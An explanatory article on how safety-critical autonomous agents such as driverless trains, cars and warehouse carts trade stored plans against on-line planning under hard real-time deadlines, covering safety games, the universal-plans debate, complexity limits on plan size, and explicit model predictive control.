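# Stored plans and on-line planning for safety-critical agents with hard real-time deadlines

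## Choosing an action before a deadline

An autonomous agent, such as a driverless train or a self-driving car, is a controller that repeatedly reads its sensors, estimates the state of the world, chooses an action, and sends commands to its motors and brakes. It often has little time to choose. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers almost 28 metres in the two seconds that a slow program might take to decide to brake. Designers can work out responses in advance and store them, so that the running agent only has to find the right one, or they can give the agent a model of its surroundings and a program that computes a plan on the spot. Many controllers do some of both.

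The choice matters most in safety-critical systems, where a wrong or late action can injure people and someone must argue before the system goes into service that it will behave acceptably. Research on the question draws on AI planning, control theory, and real-time computing, the study of programs that must produce results on time.

### Agent and environment

An environment model describes the states the world can be in and how actions change them. The simplest kind, set out in *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024), has finitely many states, actions that each turn one state into exactly one other, an initial state and at least one goal state. A plan for such a model can be a plain list of actions, provided nobody else acts while the agent carries it out.

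An agent on a road is never the only one acting, so Joseph Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, models the environment as a state machine with two types of action. The agent triggers the controllable actions. The uncontrollable ones are state changes that the environment makes regardless of the agent's goals. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, gives the example of a self-driving car, which controls its speed and steering but not the other vehicles, the pedestrians or the weather. He describes the agent and the environment as two players in a game.

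In *An Introduction to Automatic Synthesis of Discrete and Timed Controllers*, Cassez, Larsen and colleagues treat uncontrollable actions as adversarial because a controller should be correct however its environment behaves. Imagining an opponent is a convenient way to cover every case, even when the environment includes a pedestrian who is not trying to be hit. But a model that allows the environment too many moves may leave the agent with no acceptable plan, while a model that allows too few gives a guarantee that does not cover everything the real environment can do.

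When the environment acts as an opponent, a plan has to specify the agent's next action after each possible reaction, which a single list of actions cannot do. A plan that gives an action for every state it covers is called a policy.

### A six-state example

Suppose a delivery cart in a warehouse starts at the Depot and can reach its customer by a ramp or a corridor. The ramp runs beside an aisle that forklifts use.

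| State | What the cart can do | What the environment can do |
|---|---|---|
| Depot | take the ramp → Ramp; take the corridor → Corridor | nothing |
| Ramp | drive on → Delivered | wet floor makes the cart slip → Aisle |
| Aisle | cross → Delivered | a forklift arrives → Collision |
| Corridor | drive on → Delivered | a worker sends the cart back → Depot |
| Delivered | nothing | nothing |
| Collision | nothing | nothing |

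The cart may also stand still anywhere, and the environment may act before the cart's action takes effect. Collision is the bad state, and Delivered is the target state.

For Sifakis, planning means finding a part of this graph that meets three conditions. It must not contain the bad state. It must be closed under uncontrollable actions, so that nothing the environment does can push the agent out of it. The agent must also be able to reach the target inside it by triggering controllable actions.

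The usual computation works by elimination. The algorithm for safety games in *Towards Efficient Controller Synthesis Techniques for Logical LTL Games* (2023) starts with the harmless states, keeps only those where the controller has a move that stays in the set whatever the environment does next, and repeats until the set stops shrinking. For the cart, the first set contains every state except Collision. The first pass removes Aisle, because a forklift can turn it into Collision. The second removes Ramp, because a slip there leads to Aisle, which is no longer in the set. Depot, Corridor and Delivered remain, and no environment move leads out of them. They form a safe set, from which the agent can avoid harm indefinitely, whatever the environment does within the model. Control engineers also call this a controlled invariant set.

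The plan follows directly. At the Depot, take the corridor; in the corridor, drive on; never take the ramp.

The cart can reach Delivered, but the worker might send it back every time. *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (2025) uses a stricter definition, under which a strategy satisfies reachability only if every complete run visits the target at least once. By that standard, the corridor plan is safe but does not guarantee delivery unless the designer also assumes that the worker eventually lets the cart through.

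The example contains two kinds of goal, which Sifakis calls invariant and transient in his 2026 paper. An invariant goal, such as never colliding, must hold at every moment. A transient goal, such as completing a parking manoeuvre, ends once the agent has reached it. The cart needs both kinds, because it could stay safe by never leaving the Depot but would then deliver nothing. The 2018 paper makes a slightly different distinction, between critical properties, which the agent may never violate, and best-effort properties, such as a good trade-off between performance and resource use. The agent's goal manager gives priority to the critical properties.

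### What an agent stores and what it computes

Sifakis notes that, for a finite model, algorithms can compute a maximal controller, one that includes all the plans meeting the goals. Designers can compute it before the agent runs and keep it as a stored plan. In the cart example, the safe part of the graph excludes the ramp but keeps every other action, including waiting at the Depot. Because the controller keeps all these options, a designer can add a preference about energy use or punctuality without rechecking safety, as long as the preference only selects among permitted actions.

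However, environment models are generally infinite, and the plans for them are infinite trees in which controllable and uncontrollable actions alternate. Sifakis holds that nobody can generate an explicit controller for an infinite or complex environment. A plan may not even exist, since that depends on the goals and on what the agent can observe and control. In practice, designers use on-line planning, in which the agent computes a plan from its current state while it operates. The plan extends only to a finite horizon, measured in steps or time. In receding-horizon planning, the agent executes the first step and then plans again from the new state.

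Planning over even a finite horizon can take a lot of computation. The tree that Sifakis (2026) describes branches on every controllable action and then on every uncontrollable action that applies, so its size grows exponentially with the number of rounds. With three possible actions and four possible reactions in each round, five rounds give 12⁵, or about 249,000, branches, and ten rounds give about 62 billion.

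The 2018 account describes several ways to cope. Heuristics, or rules of thumb, steer the search towards promising branches. A plan skeleton is a stored plan whose structure is fixed but whose parameters, objects or sub-steps are filled in at run time. Designers can also change what the agent observes and controls. For example, tyres that grip on a wet floor would remove the slip from the cart's graph and make the ramp safe without better planning. Lastly, for simple safety goals such as avoiding harmful states, a finite exploration from the current state may suffice, but one that is too short can miss harm. A cart that checks only one action and one reaction ahead finds that the ramp can lead to the aisle but finds no collision, so it takes the ramp. How far ahead the agent must look depends on how early harm becomes unavoidable.

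Sifakis compares five machines to show how the mixture of stored plans and on-line planning varies. A thermostat stores its entire controller, an automaton with two modes that switches the heating on at a minimum temperature and off at a maximum. While running, it does little more than compare numbers. Sifakis does not count it as autonomous, because an explicit controller with a fixed set of goals makes all its decisions.

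The automatic train shuttle usually has a stored, explicit controller for its safety properties, and computes on line the commands that adapt it to a changing load and keep the ride comfortable. If the stored controller overrides the on-line commands whenever the two conflict, a poor on-line result at worst makes the ride less comfortable.

Chess has finitely many positions, so the maximal controller exists in principle, but there are far too many positions to store. A chess robot therefore looks at the board and chooses among strategies during play, rather than following an explicit controller worked out in advance. Each strategy is tied to a sub-goal in a hierarchy, and the robot speeds up the work by using stored patterns of plans and their associated methods.

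The soccer robot also computes its plans on line, from its environment model and the current state of play. It stores patterns too, and uses learning techniques to estimate parameters. It differs from the chess robot mainly in that the players and ball keep moving while it plans, and Sifakis places it under hard real-time constraints.

The paper gives no comparable method for the self-driving car. The number of vehicles and objects around the car changes unpredictably, traffic rules are hard to formalise, and the goals of different cars can conflict. Elsewhere, the paper describes a car that starts with a built-in environment model and a repository of known object types, maps and coordination patterns. As it drives, the car updates the model by matching what it perceives to the stored patterns, then plans from the result. So even the most adaptive of the five machines relies heavily on material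 prepared at design time.

By 2026 Sifakis gives more weight to on-line planning. He contrasts his own agent architecture, which computes plans on line to adapt to unforeseen situations, with belief-desire-intention agents, which retrieve plans from a library written beforehand. But he also calls for failure rates of around 10⁻⁸ per hour in safety-critical tasks, which he considers impossible with current AI components.

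### Where deadlines come from

The cart's graph does not include time, but the speed of a decision can change which plans are correct. Suppose the cart can see a forklift four seconds before the forklift reaches the crossing, and needs three seconds to clear the aisle after the order to cross. A controller that always answers in under a second gets the cart out in time, so Aisle and Ramp are no longer states to avoid. The ramp becomes the better route because it ends in delivery whether or not the cart slips, while the worker in the corridor can keep turning the cart back forever. If the controller sometimes needs 1.2 seconds, the cart must keep to the corridor.

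In games of this sort, the outcome depends on when the players act as well as on what they do. *On the Synthesis of Discrete Controllers* (Maler, Pnueli and Sifakis, 1995) gives algorithms that find winning strategies for these games on timed automata, which are state graphs with clocks attached. *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* notes that deciding whether any strategy guarantees reaching the target in a timed game is EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the computation grows exponentially with the size of the game's description.

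Real-time engineers classify deadlines by what happens after a miss. *Dawn of the Dead(line Misses)* (Chen, Günzel and colleagues, 2024) defines a hard real-time system as one that tolerates no miss, because the result may be catastrophic. Other systems tolerate occasional misses, and their deadlines are firm if a late result is useless and soft if it still has some value. A car that computes its emergency braking too late has missed a hard deadline, but the same car's route planning can have a soft one. A soccer robot that works out a pass after the ball has gone has, strictly, missed a firm deadline, so Sifakis uses "hard" more loosely than textbooks do. The paper also cites a survey of industrial real-time systems in which 67% of the timing constraints were soft.

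*Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) points out that no real system is hard real-time under a strict definition, since hardware can break. Chen and colleagues note that safety standards such as IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 set an upper bound on the probability of failure, which can be very low without being zero. A hard deadline is best understood to mean that any miss, however rare, counts as a system failure, and that the designer must show that the software will not cause one while the hardware works.

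That requirement makes the average running time almost irrelevant. Suppose a planner with a 100-millisecond deadline takes 20 milliseconds on 999 calls out of 1,000 and 400 milliseconds on the remaining one. Its average is about 20 milliseconds, but at ten calls a second it misses a deadline roughly every 100 seconds. A program that always takes 60 milliseconds is three times slower on average but never misses. The relevant measure is the worst-case execution time, an upper bound on how long a program can take on given hardware over all permitted inputs. *Real-Time scheduling* (2015) describes the standard model, in which each task has such a bound and a deadline measured from the input that activates it. Every activation must finish in time, even though the tasks run concurrently on the same hardware.

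A controller that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If every late decision counted as a failure, meeting Sifakis's figure of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour would require fewer than three late decisions in ten trillion. No feasible amount of timing measurements on a test track can establish that, so designers want a bound they can derive from the program and the hardware.

### Predictability, and what each choice costs

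Predictability is how well people can know a system's response time and choice of action before it runs. One can be predictable without the other. A small lookup table is predictable in both. A planner that a timer stops after 50 milliseconds can have a predictable response time, but its choice may depend on how far the search got. A deterministic search with no time limit always returns the same action for the same input, but may return it long after the deadline.

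Proving that an agent is safe does not require predicting everything it will do. For the cart at the Depot, the proof must show that it will not take the ramp, but need not show whether it will wait or take the corridor. On-line planners depend on this distinction, because a designer may be able to limit their choices without being able to foresee them.

A stored plan gives the agent an action only in states that its designers or their model included. An on-line planner can also handle combinations that nobody listed, but it relies on the same kind of model, so neither method can account for an object that the model cannot represent. Looking up a stored action is quick and its time is easy to bound, but the memory required grows with the number of situations stored. On-line planning uses less memory but requires more computation when the agent has the least time.

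Engineers can examine a stored plan without time pressure. With on-line planning, they must either prove something about every plan the program could produce or add a run-time check, a test that each plan or action must pass before the agent executes it. If a plan fails the check, the agent needs an alternative, typically a fallback manoeuvre. This is a stored action sequence, such as braking to a stop, that takes the agent to a safe set. The planning, the check and the start of the manoeuvre must then all fit within the same deadline.

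## Storing an action for every state

A designer with a finite environment model can make every decision before the agent runs. The complete stored plan contains an action, or a set of permitted actions, for each state from which the agent can still meet its goals. Whether such a plan is practical depends on the number of states.

### Computing the plan backwards

The elimination that gave the delivery cart its safe set rescans all the surviving states on every pass. On a chain of 1,000 states where each pass removes only one, that means 1,000 passes. A better version starts from the bad states and follows the arrows of the graph backwards, so it looks only at states that the last removal affects:

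1. For each state, list the arrows that lead into it and count the controllable actions available in it. Standing still counts as an action wherever the agent can do it.
2. Mark the bad states and put them in a queue.
3. Take a state from the queue and examine each arrow into it. If the arrow is an uncontrollable action, mark the state it comes from and add that state to the queue. If the arrow is a controllable action, delete the action, and mark and queue the state it comes from only if no actions are left there.
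4. Repeat step 3 until the queue is empty, never queuing the same state twice.

For the cart, the algorithm marks Aisle and Ramp, the same two states as before, and then deletes "take the ramp" from the Depot. The Depot still has other actions, so it stays unmarked and the queue empties. Not counting standing still, the algorithm has examined three of the graph's eight arrows.

The unmarked states are a fixed point, so another round would change nothing. They are also the largest safe set. The algorithm marks a state only if the environment can move the agent from it to a marked state, or if every action available to the agent leads to a marked state, so no controller could keep the agent safe from that state. The remaining actions make up the maximal controller.

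Each state enters the queue at most once and the algorithm examines each arrow at most once, so time and memory grow in proportion to the number of states and arrows. An ordinary computer can process a graph with a million states and ten arrows per state in seconds. A separate program can check the table just as quickly by confirming that each stored state has a permitted action, and that every permitted action and every uncontrollable action leads to another stored state. The safety argument then does not depend on the program that built the table.

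An agent stays safe if it takes any safe action in each state, but taking any action that keeps delivery possible does not guarantee delivery, because the cart could keep waiting at the Depot. To guarantee that the agent reaches a target, the designer can run a second backward computation, which builds a set of states starting from the target. It adds a state once the agent has an action that leads into the set whatever the environment does. If the designer records the round in which each state is added, the agent can choose actions that lower this number at every step until it reaches the target.

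### Deadlines inside the model

The same approach works when the environment model includes time. Abdeddaïm, Asarin and colleagues applied it in *Planning Robust Temporal Plans* to a planetary rover that has to photograph several sites and contact an orbiter during fixed windows. They used timed game automata, the state graphs with clocks that Maler, Pnueli and Sifakis introduced. Conditions on the clocks determine when an action may happen and how long the system may remain in a state. For instance, the rover can control when it starts taking a picture but not when it finishes, which is between two and four time units later.

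Clock readings are real numbers, so the model has infinitely many configurations. But these fall into finitely many classes whose members behave alike, so an algorithm can work backwards over the classes as it would over ordinary states, and again produce a table. For a problem with two pictures and a deadline of six time units, the stored strategy covers five combinations of pictures not started, under way and finished. For each combination, it gives the clock readings at which the rover should wait and those at which it should start the next picture.

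As in the cart's race with the forklift, the designer must also add the controller's delay (here, the lookup time) to the model or show that it is too short to matter.

Clocks make the table grow quickly, because the number of classes rises exponentially with the number of clocks. Abdeddaïm and colleagues note that classical backward algorithms suffer from this state explosion. They used Uppaal-Tiga, which explores forward from the initial state until it finds a successful run, then works backwards through the states it has visited. It can stop once it has a strategy for the initial state, so it may not find every state from which the agent could succeed. This saves computation but can leave the table incomplete, and an agent that ends up outside the explored states has no stored action.

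State explosion also occurs in untimed models. Designers usually write down facts that can be true or false and rules for changing them, rather than drawing a graph state by state. Bäckström, Jonsson and Jonsson point out in *Macros, Reactive Plans and Compact Representations* that such a description stands for an exponentially larger graph. For example, twelve delivery carts with six states each have 6¹², or about 2.2 billion, joint states. An algorithm whose running time is proportional to the size of the graph can therefore take time exponential in the length of the description.

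### The dispute over universal plans

AI researchers argued in the late 1980s about whether this growth ruled out complete stored plans. Classical planners of the period took one initial state and one final state and produced a sequence of actions between them. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, Schoppers (1987) specified only a goal condition. His planner automatically built a "universal plan" with a reaction for every anticipated situation, and the environment's behaviour determined which part the robot executed. One of his examples was a robot stacking blocks while a baby knocked them over.

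Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, presented the idea as trading space for time. The robot stores reactions for classes of situations and, on average, selects a response faster than it could by reasoning one out. He thought storing everything and computing everything were both undesirable, but defended using more memory than his critics wanted. For a hard deadline, the designer needs to know the longest lookup rather than the average. If the plan is a decision tree, this is easy to find because it is the number of tests on the longest branch.

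His main critic was Matthew Ginsberg of Stanford. In *Universal Planning*, Ginsberg defined a universal plan as any function from possible situations to primitive actions, which the agent can execute immediately. He was willing to ignore the time needed to compute the plan in advance and asked only how large it would be.

Ginsberg counts the possible plans and compares the total with the number of circuits that could implement them. Suppose the agent has *n* sensors that each read 0 or 1, and *a* actuators that are each on or off. Ginsberg assumes that every combination of readings can occur and that the readings are enough to determine the right action, so there are 2ⁿ situations. A plan assigns one of 2ᵃ combinations of actuator settings to each situation, so the number of possible plans is 2ᵃ raised to the power 2ⁿ.

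Now suppose that a circuit of *g* logic gates, each with two inputs, implements the plan. There are 16 possible types of gate. Each of the 2*g* gate inputs and *a* actuators takes its signal from one of *g* + *n* places. That allows at most 16ᵍ × (*g* + *n*)²ᵍ⁺ᵃ circuits. Taking logarithms to base 2, there are enough circuits for all the plans only when

4*g* + (2*g* + *a*) log₂(*g* + *n*) ≥ *a* × 2ⁿ.

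The left side grows only slightly faster than *g*, so *g* has to grow almost as fast as 2ⁿ. Solving for a single actuator, which only decides whether to act, gives these sizes:

| | 20 sensors | 50 sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Situations | 1,048,576 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Plain table, one bit per situation | 131 kilobytes | about 141 terabytes |
| Gates needed for a typical plan | about 31,000 | about 12 trillion |

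Ginsberg puts the number of gates on the order of 2ⁿ. The exact solution is smaller, by a factor of about 34 for 20 sensors and 91 for 50, but it still grows exponentially. Better wiring would not much reduce the number of gates that most plans need. With 20 sensors, circuits with 10% fewer gates than the table gives could implement fewer than one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ of the possible plans.

A cheap modern controller can easily store the 20-sensor plan but not the 50-sensor plan. Visiting every situation in the larger plan would take 13 days, even at a billion per second. Ginsberg concluded that an agent in a complex domain must be able to do some reasoning at run time.

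### Structure, memory and likely contingencies

David Chapman had helped build Pengi, a program that played a video game without constructing plans. In *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989), he objected that the counting argument concerns arbitrary functions. The same reasoning would show that vision is impossible, because an arbitrary function of an image needs a circuit whose size grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Real tasks are far from arbitrary, because the rules of a domain exclude many combinations of inputs and an agent can often treat large groups of the remaining ones alike.

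His second objection was that an agent can keep state, which means it can remember something from one sensor reading to the next. Ginsberg's universal plan responds only to the current readings. A small memory lets an agent examine a scene piece by piece instead of processing all of it at once, as a circuit without memory would have to.

Chapman demonstrated both points on a problem that Ginsberg had chosen as a hard case, stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". Nine blocks have more than 9!, or 362,880, possible arrangements. Chapman's program, Blockhead, copies any stack of blocks it is shown, and he ran it on a scene of 45 blocks with about 10⁵⁶ configurations. A circuit of 152 gates makes the decisions and controls a simulated visual system, which has a handful of markers that the circuit can place on blocks and move.

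To copy a block, Blockhead puts one marker on the block in the model stack and searches for another block with the same letter. It moves another marker up to the top of whatever lies on that second block, then moves the junk to the table one piece at a time until the block is clear. Then it puts the block on the new stack and moves the first marker up to the next letter. It never needs to know where the other blocks are, so it doesn't have to distinguish most of the 10⁵⁶ configurations.

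The 152 gates are only part of the system. The visual system does the searching, and in Chapman's implementation it read the simulation's data directly instead of analysing an image. Ginsberg had already made a related complaint about a solution by the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, which relied on sensors designed for the fruitcake problem, such as one that reported which block to move first. Blockhead's operations are more general, but perception still does some of the work that the plan would otherwise do. Although the circuit responds quickly at every step, a taller heap of junk takes more steps to clear, so a designer with a deadline would have to bound the height of the heap as well as the delay through the gates.

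Schoppers later found, in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (1994), that universal plans for stacking *N* blocks grow in proportion to *N*³, although the number of states is about *N*ᴺ. For nine blocks, *N*³ is 729 and *N*ᴺ is about 387 million. The plans can be this much smaller because their rules use variables. A rule about "the block on top of the one I need" covers every block that could be there, and the robot fills in the particular block at run time.

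Ginsberg's position was narrower than his conclusion suggests. At the end of his article, he says he would not argue against planning in advance for all reasonably likely, or even vaguely likely, contingencies. If something else happens, the agent must plan again or accept the limits of its design. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (Ginsberg, 1989) distinguishes plans that specify an action in every situation from caches that cover only some situations and mostly store the results of earlier planning. Ginsberg believed Chapman accepted this distinction too.

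Likelihood is a poor guide to what a safety-critical agent should store. A vaguely likely contingency may happen once a year, which is about 10,000 times the failure rate that Sifakis asks for. Designers can leave rare situations without a tailored response only if some default, such as braking, is safe in all of them. The stored plan can then avoid harm in every situation, even if it doesn't always get the job done.

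### Small, fast and complete

Ginsberg's count applies to a typical function and Chapman's reply to a particular task, so neither shows whether small plans exist for the kinds of problem that people describe with a few rules. Two results from the 1990s address this question using complexity theory, the study of how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size.

Growth is polynomial if some fixed power of the input size *n*, such as *n*³, bounds it. Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, eventually overtakes every polynomial. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if nobody knows how to find one that quickly. The polynomial hierarchy is a series of classes built on NP. A typical first-level problem is to decide whether some choice works, and a typical second-level problem is to decide whether some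 choice works against every possible reply. Each further level adds another choice or reply. The hierarchy collapses if, from some level on, these additions make no difference. Most theorists believe it does not collapse, but nobody has proved this.

Selman's *Near-Optimal Plans, Tractability, and Reactivity* (1994) gives the first result, which concerns universal plans that always follow a shortest route to the goal. As Jonsson and Bäckström restate it, some blocks-world goals have no such plan that is polynomial in both size and running time, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The result depends on requiring a shortest route. A robot that accepts a longer one can follow short rules to unstack the misplaced blocks onto the table and then build the towers from the bottom up, using at most two moves per block.

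Jonsson and Bäckström, in *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996), dropped that demand and required only that the plan reach the goal. Their environment model consists of facts that are true or false, and actions with preconditions and effects. Only the agent's actions change the state, so the model is a game in which the environment has no moves. A plan is sound if it selects only actions that are possible in the current state and reports success exactly when the goal holds. It can also signal that it cannot handle the state.

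They define several kinds of completeness. At minimum, they require a plan to be acceptance-complete, which means that following it from any state where the goal is reachable leads to the goal in finitely many steps. A plan is strongly rejection-complete if it immediately signals "cannot handle" in every state where the goal is unreachable. Immediacy matters in practice because an agent that first tries futile actions may lose its chance of reaching an alternative goal.

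Their main theorem is that, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, universal plans cannot in general be polynomial in size, polynomial in running time and acceptance-complete at once. The size limit covers both the stored plan and the working memory it uses.

The proof turns a stored plan into a solver for 3SAT, a problem in NP. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each containing three conditions of the form "this variable is true" or "this variable is false". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies at least one condition in every clause. Every problem in NP can be translated into 3SAT in polynomial time, so a fast method for 3SAT would give a fast method for all of them.

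For *n* variables, there are (2*n*)³ = 8*n*³ possible clauses. Jonsson and Bäckström build a planning problem with one fact for each possible clause, recording whether the agent has marked it as satisfied, and two facts for each variable, recording whether the agent has set it to true or to false. The agent can set each variable only once, and can mark a clause after setting a variable in a way that satisfies it. The goal is to mark every clause.

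The formula determines only the initial state, where the box for every clause not in the formula is already ticked. With three variables there are 216 boxes, so a formula with five distinct clauses starts with 211 ticked. The agent can tick the other five exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

The goal and the actions are the same for every formula with *n* variables, so one universal plan has to handle them all. To test a formula, a program sets up its initial state and follows the plan until it reports success or failure. Each action requires that the fact it makes true is still false, so no action can be repeated and the run ends within 8*n*³ + 2*n* steps. If the plan were small and fast, the whole test would take polynomial time.

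Such a program would still need a different stored plan for each *n*, and computing those plans might take centuries. Complexity theorists call this kind of help advice, meaning a string that depends only on the length of the input and can be arbitrarily hard to compute. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton had shown in 1982 that if polynomial-sized advice made every problem in NP solvable in polynomial time, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. The theorem follows, and it implies that unlimited computation at design time does not help, because the obstacle is the size of the stored plan.

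This also limits Chapman's reply. The tick-box problem has plenty of structure, since its rules fit in a paragraph, no action ever makes a fact false, each action has at most two preconditions, and the solutions are short. Structure helps when it makes the right action easy to work out, and a short list of rules does not guarantee that. Jonsson and Bäckström add that the theorem still applies to universal plans that use Schoppers's variables, and that Selman's brief study of universal plans with internal state gave discouraging results.

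### Giving up size or time

Jonsson and Bäckström then show that a complete plan is easy to construct if the designer drops either limit. Both constructions satisfy acceptance-completeness and strong rejection-completeness.

If a large plan is acceptable, the designer finds a shortest route to the goal from every state and stores the route's first action. A decision tree that tests one fact at each level lets the agent look up these actions quickly. With 50 facts, the agent finds its action after 50 tests, although the tree has about 10¹⁵ leaves.

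If the plan is allowed to be slow, the agent can store a planner instead. On every call, the planner searches for a shortest route from the current state and returns only the first action. The same program works for every problem, so its size does not grow. The route may be exponentially long, however, so storing all of it could take exponential working memory. The proof therefore starts with a program that guesses the route one action at a time and remembers only the current state, then uses Savitch's theorem to replace the guessing with systematic search.

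Savitch's method tries every state as a possible halfway point along the route, then treats each half in the same way. With 50 facts, it needs to store at most about 50 nested halfway states of 50 bits each, or 2,500 bits plus some bookkeeping, but it may try the same states an astronomical number of times. Practical planners use more memory to avoid that repetition. They cannot avoid the underlying difficulty in every case, because planning in this kind of model is PSPACE-complete, as Bylander (1994) showed in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*. This means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

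The planner must return shortest routes, or the agent may undo one step with the next and never reach the goal. Where shortest routes can be found in polynomial time, the second construction is both small and fast. Jonsson and Bäckström left open the case where some route is easy to find but a shortest one is not.

The two constructions are the extreme forms of stored plans and on-line planning.

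In *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström later tried a third approach, plans that make random choices. They proved that small and fast randomised plans exist for one restricted but still PSPACE-complete class of problems, under a definition of completeness that allows for chance. In experiments, neither their randomised planner nor the deterministic planner Graphplan was consistently faster. Randomised plans are also somewhat less predictable, because two runs from the same state can differ.

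### What this means for a particular machine

The theorems concern families of problems that grow without limit, whereas a particular machine presents a single problem of fixed size. Jonsson and colleagues note that it is meaningless to ask whether one universal plan runs in polynomial time, because its input has a fixed size. For one train or one warehouse cart, the designer can count the states and check whether the table fits in the available memory. Aircraft collision-avoidance systems and some industrial controllers rely on precomputed tables.

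The results also describe only the worst case. If the hierarchy does not collapse, some families have no small, fast and complete plan, but any given family may still have one. Bäckström and colleagues observe that a universal plan is a set of plans, one for each state from which the goal is reachable, and that these plans often share long stretches. Engineers commonly write such a plan as an algorithm or a state machine instead of listing an action for each state. A short program can be easier to store than a table but harder to check, because an engineer cannot go through it one state at a time.

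Acceptance-completeness is demanding because the plan must reach the goal from every state where that is possible. The theorem does not cover an agent that gives up on some solvable problems, and that agent's plan can be as small as the designer likes. The smallest such plan always returns the "cannot handle" signal, which corresponds to the cart staying at the Depot. It runs instantly and never attempts an impossible action. Designers can choose a plan anywhere between this one and a complete one, provided that the agent has something safe to do in the states the plan does not cover.

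## Precomputed control laws and collision-avoidance tables

The warehouse cart had six named states, but most machines have positions and speeds that can take any value in a range, so a designer cannot list their states one by one. There are two common ways to store a complete plan for such machines. Explicit model predictive control divides the range into regions and stores a formula for each region. ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, stores numbers at the points of a grid and interpolates between them.

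### One formula per region

Model predictive control (MPC) is the form of receding-horizon planning used in control engineering. At each step, the controller finds the sequence of inputs that minimises a cost function while staying within all the limits. If the model and the limits are linear and the cost is a sum of squares, this calculation is a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem.

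*The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems* (Bemporad, Morari and colleagues, 2002) showed that designers can solve the optimization problem in model predictive control (MPC) once for all states, an approach called explicit MPC. They treat the current state as a parameter, and the best input is then a continuous, piecewise-linear function of it. The running controller only has to evaluate that function.

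Suppose the state is a single number *x*, the next state is *x* + *u*, and the input *u* must lie between −1 and 1. The horizon is one step and the cost is (*x* + *u*)² + *u*², which penalises distance from zero and effort. The slope of the cost with respect to *u* is 2*x* + 4*u*, so the cost is lowest at *u* = −*x*/2. This input is allowed only when *x* is between −2 and 2. When *x* is above 2, the cost keeps falling as *u* decreases to −1, so the controller applies −1.

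| State | Stored input | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| *x* < −2 | *u* = 1 | *x* + 1 |
| −2 ≤ *x* ≤ 2 | *u* = −*x*/2 | *x*/2 |
| *x* > 2 | *u* = −1 | *x* − 1 |

These three rows are enough to prove what the controller does from each of infinitely many starting points. Outside the middle region, each step brings *x* one unit closer to zero, and inside it, each step halves *x*. From *x* = 10, the state reaches the middle region in eight steps and stays there. The proof relies on the model, however. If a disturbance pushes *x* outwards by 1.2 at every step, then under the same controller *x* starts at 10 and moves 0.2 further from zero each step.

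For larger problems, the off-line solver considers which limits could bind, meaning that the best plan reaches them exactly. It treats these limits as equations, which makes the best inputs a linear function of the state. It then keeps the states where these inputs break no other limit and where relaxing a binding limit would not make the plan worse. These states form a region with flat faces.

The stored law gives exactly the same control inputs as solving the quadratic program on line, as Bemporad (2015) explains in *A Multiparametric Quadratic Programming Algorithm with Polyhedral Computations*. It therefore has the same stability and performance properties, as *The explicit solution of model predictive control via multiparametric quadratic programming* also explains. Designers typically tune an on-line controller in simulation, then generate the stored version for deployment.

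### Regions, memory and look-up time

With a horizon of two steps, the example has two inputs, each of which can be at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between. Five of the nine combinations occur, with boundaries between their regions at *x* = ±5/3 and ±3. A third step gives 27 combinations and seven regions. The controller applies only the first input. In the two-step case, that input is the same on both sides of ±3, so the designer can merge those regions and store three rows again.

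The number of regions grows this slowly only because the state is a single number. In the worst case, it grows exponentially with the dimension of the state and the number of constraints, according to *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2022). Each extra step in the horizon adds constraints.

*Parallel Explicit Tube Model Predictive Control* (2019) compares a fully stored control law with two alternatives at horizons of 10 to 100 steps. The memory needed for the fully stored law grew very fast with the horizon. The second controller solved the whole problem on line with a standard solver, qpOASES, and took 3 milliseconds at 100 steps. The third, which was the fastest at long horizons, stored solutions to small parts of the problem and combined them on line. It took 0.14 milliseconds and needed 36 kilobytes for 465 regions, whatever the horizon.

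A controller that stores regions must also find the one that contains the current state. The straightforward method is to test the regions in turn, and *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Constrained Linear Systems* (2022) reports that this takes computation proportional to the total number of region faces. A search tree is faster because each comparison rules out a share of the remaining regions. According to *Parallel Explicit Model Predictive Control* (2019), the search time grows with the logarithm of the number of regions. A balanced tree would find one of 465 regions in about nine comparisons. The memory still grows in proportion to the number of regions.

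*Explicit MPC*, from MathWorks' control software documentation, lists the run-time steps: estimate the state, find the region, look up its constants and evaluate a linear function. The time each step takes has a tight upper bound. Such bounds are harder to derive for on-line solvers, but *Exact Worst-Case Execution-Time Analysis for Implicit Model Predictive Control* (2023) derives one for a solver running on a small microcontroller.

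### Replacing the regions with a neural network

A small neural network can replace a large set of regions. Many networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. Such a network is itself a piecewise-linear function, and Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) note in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the number of pieces it can represent grows exponentially with its number of layers.

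The savings in memory and computation time can be large even for small systems. *Stability Verification* cites an earlier controller with two state variables and one input, whose explicit law needed 518 kilobytes and took 12.9 milliseconds per evaluation. A network that approximated this law needed 17 kilobytes and took 1.5 milliseconds.

But the network no longer gives the same inputs as the original law, so the designer needs a new argument that it is good enough. *Stability Verification* makes this argument with mixed-integer programming, a form of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. A ReLU is either on or off, so a yes-or-no variable can represent it. The solver searches all states for the largest gap between the network and the trusted MPC law, and a small enough gap guarantees that the network also keeps the system stable. In the worst case, this search grows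 exponentially with both the number of constraints and the number of neurons, which is worse than computing the explicit law. The designer saves memory on the machine but has to do more work beforehand, and the verification of a large network may never finish.

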